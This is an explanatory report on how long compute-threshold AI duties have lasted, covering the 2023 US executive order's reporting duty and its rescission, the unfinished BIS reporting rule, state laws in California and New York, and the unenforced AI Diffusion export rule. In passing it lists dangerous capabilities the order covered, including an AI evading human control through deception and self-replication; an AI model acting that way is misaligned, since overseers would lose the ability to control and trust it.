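# How long reporting-only compute triggers have lasted compared with heavier AI duties

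## What a reporting-only compute trigger is, and what counts as survival

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. A company that uses more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence model takes on some duty. The unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one at 10^25. California, New York and Illinois have since put the 10^26 figure into state law.

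The laws differ in what they require of a developer above the compute threshold. Under a reporting-only trigger, the simplest arrangement, the developer must only give information to an authority. Other laws add duties to publish safety plans, submit to audits or reduce risks. Governments have since withdrawn, delayed or rewritten several of these duties, both light and heavy. Light duties may last longer because they require little, but survival can also depend on whether a duty is in an executive order or a statute, who wrote it, and whether the industry wanted it. Separating these explanations requires a common measure of how heavy a duty is and a clear definition of survival.

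### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers carry out while training a model. It is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations in a week would take more than half a million A100s.

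A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the usual approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The *Estimation* page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more, for a total of about six.

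For a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10^13), the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold. The formula assumes a "dense" model, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active parameters count. If a tenth of the trillion parameters were active, the same training run would come to about 10^25 FLOP.

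The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. By the European Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, 25,000 of these chips running at half their peak speed would perform roughly 10^26 FLOP in three months.

Neither method determines which computation to count. The Commission wants the cumulative total, including computation used to generate private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. Safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns do not count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent and downstream companies repeat it constantly. New York's legislators later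 included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, a wide margin for a model near a threshold. An error of that size either way would put the trillion-parameter example anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^26. Outside estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which spans the American threshold. In practice, regulators therefore depend on the developer's own figure to determine whether a duty applies. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could in principle confirm that figure without seeing the model itself, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism in place for doing so.

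### Why lawmakers use it anyway

The main attraction of a compute trigger is that a government can ask about a model before it is trained, because a company planning a training run that will cost tens of millions of dollars works out the computation beforehand. A test of dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

A high compute threshold also exempts small companies, because they can't afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, and for a 10^25 run about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. As of mid-2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The earliest one identified in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Shen and Lim write in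 *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that only three models met the thresholds in California's law when it passed in September 2025.

Epoch AI projected that this small number would grow. Its middle projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its low and high scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80. If nobody updates a threshold, it gradually covers more companies, which changes the law's effect and may create more opponents. California and New York partly address this by reserving most of their duties for "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million.

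A compute trigger's weak point is the link between compute and danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk. Each step is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a developer can get frontier performance from a training run below the threshold by fine-tuning or expanding an existing model, or by letting a smaller one "think" for longer each time someone uses it. In its example, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24.

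Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the few models worth a closer look. The safeguards a developer needs would then depend on tests of what the model can do and an assessment of its risks. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be. By that standard, a reporting duty is close to the ideal use of a compute threshold. They read the 2023 order that way, and most of the EU Act too, though they have some unease about the Act's duty to mitigate risks. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are less enthusiastic about thresholds, which they call imperfect but necessary. They want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

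This argument about good design binds no one, though, and a compute threshold alone doesn't show how heavy a law is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name thresholds. One would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. Two others would license or monitor training from 10^25 and ban it only above 10^27. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25, among other duties.

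### A scale of duties

The duties themselves can be ranked by how much they take out of the developer's hands:

1. Notifying an authority. Under the EU Act, a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP or is going to.
2. Publishing documents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a public report with each new frontier model, covering such things as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.
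3. Undergoing an audit. A draft of SB 53, the bill that became California's law, would have required yearly outside audits. The California State Assembly's analysis put the start at 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow.
4. Reducing risks to a set standard. Developers of the EU's most capable class of models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", with a code of practice to fill in what that means.
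5. Needing permission. A licensing system, like those in some of the treaty proposals, forbids the activity until an authority agrees to it.

The first two steps require the developer to provide information. The last two are substantive duties, which require the developer to do something else or refrain from doing something. Audits can belong to either group. An audit that ends in a report adds checked information, while one the developer must pass can stop a product.

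Some laws fall between steps. New York's is slightly stricter than notification and much less strict than a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which resembles a permit requirement. But the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and filing does not depend on whether the model is safe.

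Most "transparency" laws also require more than reporting. New York's text requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes the same combination of duties. In New York, the published commitments are enforceable, and a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

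How much this binds a company depends on what the company chose to promise. The state does not set the safety standard, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. So these laws require more than publishing but less than reducing risks to a set standard. The legislators seem to have wanted more than openness, since the findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

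Even a reporting-only duty has some influence on developers' behaviour. The 2023 order required developers to report the results of any safety tests but did not require them to run tests. Heim and Koessler expected companies to run them anyway, because an empty report would look irresponsible. The duty was still only to report, so a developer that had done nothing could comply by saying so. A large developer could not comply with the California and New York laws that way.

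### What can happen to a duty

A duty is in force when it applies and an authority can act on a breach. It is delayed when lawmakers postpone its start or enforcement, weakened when they cut its scope, content or penalties, and strengthened when they add to them. It is rescinded when the executive branch formally withdraws it, as happened with the 2023 order. A state duty is overridden, or preempted, when federal law displaces it.

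The remaining fate, unenforced, is easy to confuse with being in force. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later. The Commission insisted that the duties were binding in the meantime, but it could not penalize violations, so counting that period as a full year of survival would overstate how well the duties lasted.

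A law can be weakened and delayed and still exist. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and postponed enforcement until January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

All of these outcomes apply only to enacted laws. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, California's earlier and heavier safety bill, is evidence about which duties can be enacted, not how long they would have lasted. The same is true of the audits dropped from SB 53 before it passed. Counting vetoed bills as short-lived laws would make light duties look more durable by comparison. Leaving them out can also bias the comparison, since the heavy duties that do become law may be the ones with unusually strong backing. The state laws are also young.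 Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so by December 2026 it had existed for about fourteen months.

### Two rival expectations

One might expect light duties to last because few people bother to fight them. Companies resist what costs them money or exposes them to lawsuits, and filing a form with a government office does little of either. The reactions to two California bills fit this expectation. Shen and Lim report vehement opposition from technology companies to SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for serious harm. SB 53, which committee staff at the California State Assembly described as "very light-touch", drew early support from Anthropic and softer support from OpenAI and Meta, although industry lobby groups stayed opposed. Disclosure is also popular with legislators in general. By one count reported in The American Prospect, the US federal government adopted 133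 disclosure policies between 1996 and 2005. But all of this evidence is about getting laws passed, so it doesn't show how long they last.

The other expectation is that light duties have few defenders. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) describes how the costs of disclosure fall on a few organisations that notice them, while the benefits spread thinly over consumers, investors or residents who are rarely organised. Such a duty can survive for years if nobody attacks it, but it is vulnerable when a new government scraps the whole package it came in, because nobody will make the political effort to save one clause.

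Fung and colleagues' main example complicates this. The American financial disclosure rules of 1933 and 1934 grew after the Second World War, even though companies had strong reasons to get rid of them and might have been expected to succeed. Collapses and scandals in the 1960s, the 1970s and 2001 each brought demands for more information, and investors and regulators were organised enough to get it. In 1970, for instance, Congress lowered the stake at which a takeover bid had to be disclosed from 10 per cent of a company's stock to 5.

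That comfort may apply less to reports on AI training. Financial disclosures are public, and investors use them to make money. A confidential notice about a training run goes to a handful of officials, so hardly anyone outside the agency would notice if it stopped. By Fung and colleagues' reasoning, a published safety framework should find defenders more easily than a private filing, even though the framework is the heavier duty, because journalists and researchers can read it and complain about it.

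The two expectations imply different outcomes when a government reopens a package that contains both kinds of duty. If lightness protects a reporting clause, the clause should stay while the heavier ones are removed or weakened. If it does not, the reporting clause should last as long as the instrument that contains it. The legal form of that instrument then matters a great deal, because a president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a statute requires the legislature to act.

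## The US federal reporting duty of 2023 and its rescission

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a little under fifteen months later. Most of the order directed federal agencies to write guidelines, study risks or recruit specialists, but Section 4.2, a clear case of a reporting-only trigger, required the Secretary of Commerce to make private companies report on their largest AI models and computing clusters.

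### Who had to report, and what

The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what it calls dual-use foundation models. Such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities still counts if its developer has added safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests.

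A company can't be sure before training whether a model will have such abilities, so in practice the numbers mattered more than the definition. The order told Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until it did so, these defaults applied:

| What triggered a report | Default threshold |
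|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training |

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations is a thousand times lower than the general one. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million in chip time for 10^26 operations, 10^23 would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford, so this part of the duty nominally had the widest reach. The order does not specify whether a biological model also had to meet the general definition, which required tens of billions of parameters and would have excluded smaller specialist models.

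The cluster threshold is a speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical peak, so about three weeks is more realistic. The European Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip imply a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of these chips to reach the cluster threshold. A company with 25,000 of them could therefore train a reportable model in three months without owning a reportable cluster.

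Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model) and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and any measures taken to meet safety objectives. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models.

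The red-team results were supposed to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. In the meantime, companies did not have to run any tests, but they had to report the results of any they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

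Section 4.2 set no safety standard for the model to meet and required no approval or waiting period, so a company could report a planned training run and start it the same day.

### Why the order used the Defense Production Act

A president needs a statute to compel private companies to act. For these reports, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order cites the Act without specifying which of its powers it uses. *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), by the law firm Covington, notes this and identifies the Act's section on investigations, records and reports as the most likely basis.

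Commerce later confirmed that reading when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The section lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person where "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. It expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 order had already delegated the power to Commerce, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls.

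To use the power, BIS had to show that reports on AI training were relevant to defence production. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to improve how their equipment manoeuvres, and that makers of satellites and radar use it to separate signals from noise. More general models could improve all of these products, and foreign governments are working on the same improvements. Officials therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models, and whether the government should encourage more to do so. They also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

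That covers training plans and cybersecurity fairly well. It fits less well with test results on biological weapons or self-replication, which seem to concern public safety. To justify including them, BIS argued that defence companies must prepare for adversaries who use these models, and that the government might have to invest in countermeasures or ensure safeguards against theft. The argument is plausible, but it would also justify collecting nearly any information about a powerful technology.

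The law itself had supporters in both parties. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) describes presidents' use of it as routine and notes that Trump turned to it when COVID-19 struck, both to limit how many medical goods left the country and to get more essential supplies made. Those uses dealt with physical goods in short supply, whereas Biden wanted information about products that mostly did not exist yet.

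Another part of section 4.2 told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. For these rules, Biden invoked an emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015. The reporting duty on American developers did not depend on any declared emergency.

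### What the government collected in 2024

Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Act to survey AI companies. BIS sent the survey on 26 January. Three days later, the White House announced in the fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that it had compelled developers of the most powerful systems to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

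The proposed rule calls this survey mandatory, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a "pilot survey" in a September 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. Both descriptions can be right, since an agency can test a questionnaire that its recipients must answer. BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models, so during 2024 the federal duty worked as a compulsory questionnaire for selected companies. The order's "ongoing" reporting, in which any company above a threshold would report without being asked, still needed a regulation.

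Outsiders can't easily judge how much the survey produced, because the Act keeps the answers confidential. Public accounts don't include the number of companies that replied or a summary of what they sent. The survey can't have covered many finished models above 10^26. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and Grok-3, the earliest known model above it, came out the month after Trump revoked the order. The federal duty was in force, in the sense that officials used it and companies answered, but it ended just as the first models it was meant for were arriving. Most of its value in 2024 would have come from reports on planned training, security arrangements and tests of smaller models, if companies volunteered those.

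### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS announced its proposed rule on 9 September 2024, published it two days later and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have replaced the one-off questionnaire with recurring reports.

A company would email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. It would have to answer follow-up questions within seven days, unless BIS granted more time.

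Suppose a company told BIS on 15 April about a training run planned for September. If BIS sent questions on 1 May, the company's answers would be due on 31 May. If BIS found them incomplete on 10 June, the company would have until 24 June to fix them. If BIS then asked a clarifying question on 1 July, the company would have to answer by 8 July, and its next quarterly notice would be due on 15 July. A company that trained large models continuously could have been corresponding with BIS for most of the year, even though each step was small.

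A company that had reported once and then stopped the covered activity would also have had to confirm every quarter that it had nothing to report, until it had done so seven times in a row.

BIS also adjusted the thresholds. It kept 10^26 operations for general models but moved biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not have escaped the duty by splitting its chips between neighbouring buildings. BIS would also count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and treat fine-tuning as training.

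The proposed rule also expanded the list of subjects. The order lists three kinds of information for developers to report, on training, weights and red-team tests. The rule adds a fourth but presents it as part of the order: other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS's questions would have had to address all four subjects and could have gone beyond them. The duty was still only to report, but BIS would have decided how much developers had to report and could have changed that every quarter.

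BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them well resourced, and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Across 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year, while the chip time for a single training run at the threshold costs about 70 times as much. BIS did not show how it reached its estimate, but the true burden could be several times higher and still be trivial for these companies.

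### What people objected to

Because the cost was so low, the serious objections were about other things, such as the trigger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds. But a crude trigger does little harm when the duty is only to report, and a government could answer the objection by changing the trigger and keeping the reporting duty.

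Keeping the reported information secret was a harder problem. A list of every large training run planned in the United States for the next six months, with the location of the biggest clusters and a description of how each company protects its weights, would be extremely useful to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. That protects companies against disclosure by officials but not against theft, and under the proposal companies would have sent their quarterly notices by ordinary email.

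Because the reports were secret, they also lacked the outside readers who, in Fung and colleagues' account, sustain disclosure rules. Some outsiders still wanted the duty, and wanted it strengthened. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked BIS to make companies disclose unforeseen behaviour in their models within a week of discovering it. It also asked that the quarterly reports include an up-to-date overview of each company's safety and security practices. The order underlying the rule was rescinded about three months later.

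Another worry was what the government might do with the reports. The law firm Winston & Strawn observed in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* that the reports would give officials advance notice of activities they might not want exported to China. This was a natural inference, since BIS runs export controls, and the Biden administration later issued an export rule that also used a compute threshold. A company could reasonably see a harmless reporting form as the first step towards a licence requirement. BIS encouraged this reading to some extent by repeatedly justifying the reports as a way to find out whether further "action" was necessary.

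The legal objection was that the Defense Production Act did not match the order's aims. In a January 2025 policy brief on the lawful use of the Act, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that concerns about broad "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the order. Yet Biden based section 4.2 on a Cold War-era law about national defence. This is a fair criticism of the order as a whole, but it is weaker against the reporting clause alone. The questions about weapons, cyberattacks and stolen weights clearly relate to defence, and the part of the Act that BIS relied on covers information as well as production. The critics' better point is that the quarterly duty had no end date, which makes it look more like regulation than like the surveys of defence industries that BIS had long conducted. The order was rescinded before anyone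 had to settle this question.

Politicians who wanted the order repealed usually criticized it as a whole. In their 2024 election platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, calling it "dangerous" and complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. That complaint fits the order's sections on equity and civil rights much better than its duty to report training runs, but nothing in the promise suggested that the reporting duty would be spared.

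### The rescission of January 2025

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The order revokes 78 presidential actions (Federal Register, 2025). Biden's AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions connected with the West Bank. The opening paragraphs condemn the previous administration's "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and mention diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but give no reason specific to AI.

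Trump revoked the whole AI order, including section 4.2. He told the heads of two White House policy councils to review the actions agencies had already taken under all the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. In principle, they could have kept the reports and dropped the rest.

Three days later Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt with AI directly. It repeated the instruction to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. It also called for a new AI action plan within 180 days. When announcing the order, the White House complained that Biden's order had placed unnecessarily burdensome requirements on AI companies. This comes closer to criticizing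 the reporting duty, because section 4.2 was one of the few parts of Biden's order that directly required anything of AI developers. But the complaint was general, and it is hard to reconcile with a reporting burden of 5,000 hours a year.

The episode therefore counts against the idea that light duties last because nobody bothers to fight them. Nobody had to fight this duty for it to disappear along with 77 other instruments, and its light burden gave the new administration no visible reason to treat it separately. The revocation shows how exposed any duty is when it depends on one president's order. It can't show that light duties are less durable than heavy ones, because Biden's order contained no audit requirement or licence for frontier models to compare with the reporting duty.

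A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency ordinarily needs a new round of public notice and comment to repeal one. BIS did not finish the rule in the 101 days between the close of comments and the inauguration.

### The fate of the proposed rule

The unfinished reporting rule for AI models and clusters was still on the Trump administration's regulatory agenda in September 2025, eight months after the order was rescinded, according to the list in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The agenda, known as the Unified Agenda, comes out twice a year and lists the regulations that federal agencies are working on. The rule appeared under "Final Rule Stage", the heading for rules that an agency is preparing to complete.

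If BIS had formally withdrawn the rule, the agenda should have listed it among its "completed" actions. Withdrawn rules go there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*, while rules on which an agency expects to do nothing for a year go in a separate category. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of Commerce's trade-related entries, lists two withdrawn rules, and neither is the AI rule. This is weak evidence alone, because the summary omits rules unrelated to trade, but it agrees with the fuller list.

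As of September 2025, the rule had stalled but had not been formally withdrawn. Its place in the agenda is probably weak evidence of anyone's intentions, since the entry had appeared before and may have stayed only because nobody deleted it. By contrast, the same agenda specifically listed the rescission of Biden's AI export rule. The difference may be purely legal, since the export rule was already on the books and the reporting rule had never taken effect. It is unclear whether BIS has since withdrawn the reporting rule.

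The legal authority for the reports also outlasted the order. The proposed rule cited the Defense Production Act, the 2012 order that delegated the president's powers to Commerce, and Biden's AI order. Trump revoked only the AI order. BIS had planned to collect the reports under an existing paperwork clearance for its industry surveys. As long as Congress kept renewing the Act, a Commerce Secretary could have ordered another survey of AI developers without a new law.

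But the Act only permits the government to ask for reports, and after January 2025 no presidential order directed Commerce to do so. When Trump took up oversight of frontier models again in 2026, he chose a voluntary arrangement, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as stopping short of formal licensing.

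## The US export licence for large model weights

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied the 10^26 threshold to exports, requiring a licence to send the weights of certain large models abroad. Executive Order 14110 had only required companies to tell the government about such models. Under the new rule they could need its permission to export them, which is the top step on the scale of duties.

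BIS finished the Diffusion Rule while its lighter reporting rule was still stalled. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made this easier because it lets BIS change export controls without first asking for public comments. BIS could therefore issue the Diffusion Rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once and is open to comments afterwards. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

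### What needed a licence

BIS controlled weights because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's involvement, and can more easily remove the safeguards against dangerous requests. Weights are also easy to copy, so BIS argued that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. Training an equivalent model would take thousands of advanced chips, which the rule also controlled.

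Companies based in the United States or one of 18 allies, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, could receive the weights without a licence almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, provided they met security conditions. Exports to nearly everyone else needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

The rule also applied to models made abroad. A developer in Singapore that trained a model above the threshold on advanced Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a company in India, because the chips fell under American export law.

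The licence applied only to moving the weights. A developer could train a model of any size in the United States, release it there and sell access to foreign customers over the internet without BIS approval. The duty was much heavier than reporting but covered a narrower activity.

BIS estimated training compute with the same formula as the European Commission but counted more of the computation behind a model. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly on text generated by its own unpublished larger model, which took 9 × 10^25 to train. BIS would have included the larger model's training, which the Commission leaves out. The total would have been at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the small model could have needed a licence.

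This rule appeared to require less paperwork than the reporting rule. BIS expected the whole rule, including the parts on chips, to add about 800 submissions, and it estimated that the main forms would take between half an hour and an hour and a half each. Even at the higher figure, the total would be 1,200 hours, compared with the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected from the reporting rule. The estimate leaves out the effects of being refused a licence, which are the main burden of a licence requirement.

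### Exemptions and a threshold that could rise

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of these models to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. It also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A company could also train an open model further without a licence, up to a limit. That limit is 2 × 10^25 extra operations in the rule's preamble but 2.5 × 10^25 in the legal text. The second figure is presumably the intended one, since it is 25 per cent of 10^26 and the text also allows 25 per cent of a moving baseline if that is higher.

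The baseline moved because BIS also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one. It saw no point in protecting a model from theft when an equally good one could be downloaded. The legal text sets the cutoff at the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations needed no licence, even if they were above 10^26.

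If someone had published a model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations than that could have been exported without a licence. The allowance for further training of open models would also have risen to 10^26 operations. BIS specified that algorithmic improvements should not lower the 4 × 10^26 threshold. Developers could work out whether a model needed a licence from BIS guidance or from technical opinions by the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to classify the model.

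The export threshold would have been less likely to become outdated than the fixed one in the 2023 order, because it would have followed the progress of open models without a new decision. But this would also have given outsiders some control over the threshold. The text doesn't limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American rule by publishing a strong open model.

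The licence probably covered no publicly known model when BIS issued the rule, since Grok-3 was not released until a month later.

### The chip quotas and the opposition

Most of the opposition was to the rule's other half, which limited exports of AI chips. The 18 allies could buy nearly as many as they liked, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy none. Most other countries got a default quota through 2027 equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about half the number needed for one reportable cluster under Biden's order. Governments could get a larger quota by giving security assurances, and individual companies could apply for separate allowances.

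*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes an increasingly heated argument within the administration, Congress and the industry. In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They complained of "burdensome constraints on US companies" and warned that countries that couldn't get enough American chips would turn to cheap Chinese ones.

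The licence for weights played little part in this, probably because chipmakers and cloud companies stood to lose sales immediately, while model developers could keep selling access from servers in the US.

### The announcement of May 2025

Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 did not affect the export rule, which rested on the 2018 Act, so stopping the rule took a separate decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, that Jeffery Kessler, the head of the bureau, had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Commerce also promised a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and, later, a replacement.

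BIS had not formally rescinded the rule by the summer of 2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. BIS planned to remove it by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The delay is hard to blame on procedure, because if BIS could issue the rule without asking for comments, it could presumably repeal it the same way.

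### The withdrawn replacement of March 2026

BIS drafted a successor, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". It sent the rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The post also quotes an earlier agenda entry in which BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with something "more streamlined". The entry does not specify whether the licence for weights was among those portions.

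The draft was not obviously a retreat, since Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes it as restricting exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world without American approval. An administration official told reporters that it was only a draft and that discussions had been preliminary. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that officials were still working on new export rules after the withdrawal.

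The Diffusion Rule therefore stayed on the books but unenforced, while BIS continued to enforce the older chip controls. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed licences to send advanced chips to companies based in China. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) complained in a policy brief that the measures taken since had conflicted with each other. For instance, Commerce had barred sales of key components to Chinese buyers' subsidiaries while letting better chips go to China in return for a share of the revenue. The Diffusion Rule had been the first American control on model weights, so there was no older control on them to enforce instead.

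### A repealed rule and an unenforced one

A rule that an agency has chosen not to enforce still imposes a duty, unlike a repealed rule, and the agency can decide to enforce it later.

The main authority on which of these describes the Diffusion Rule is *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a 12 May decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the press release was itself a "rule" that Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

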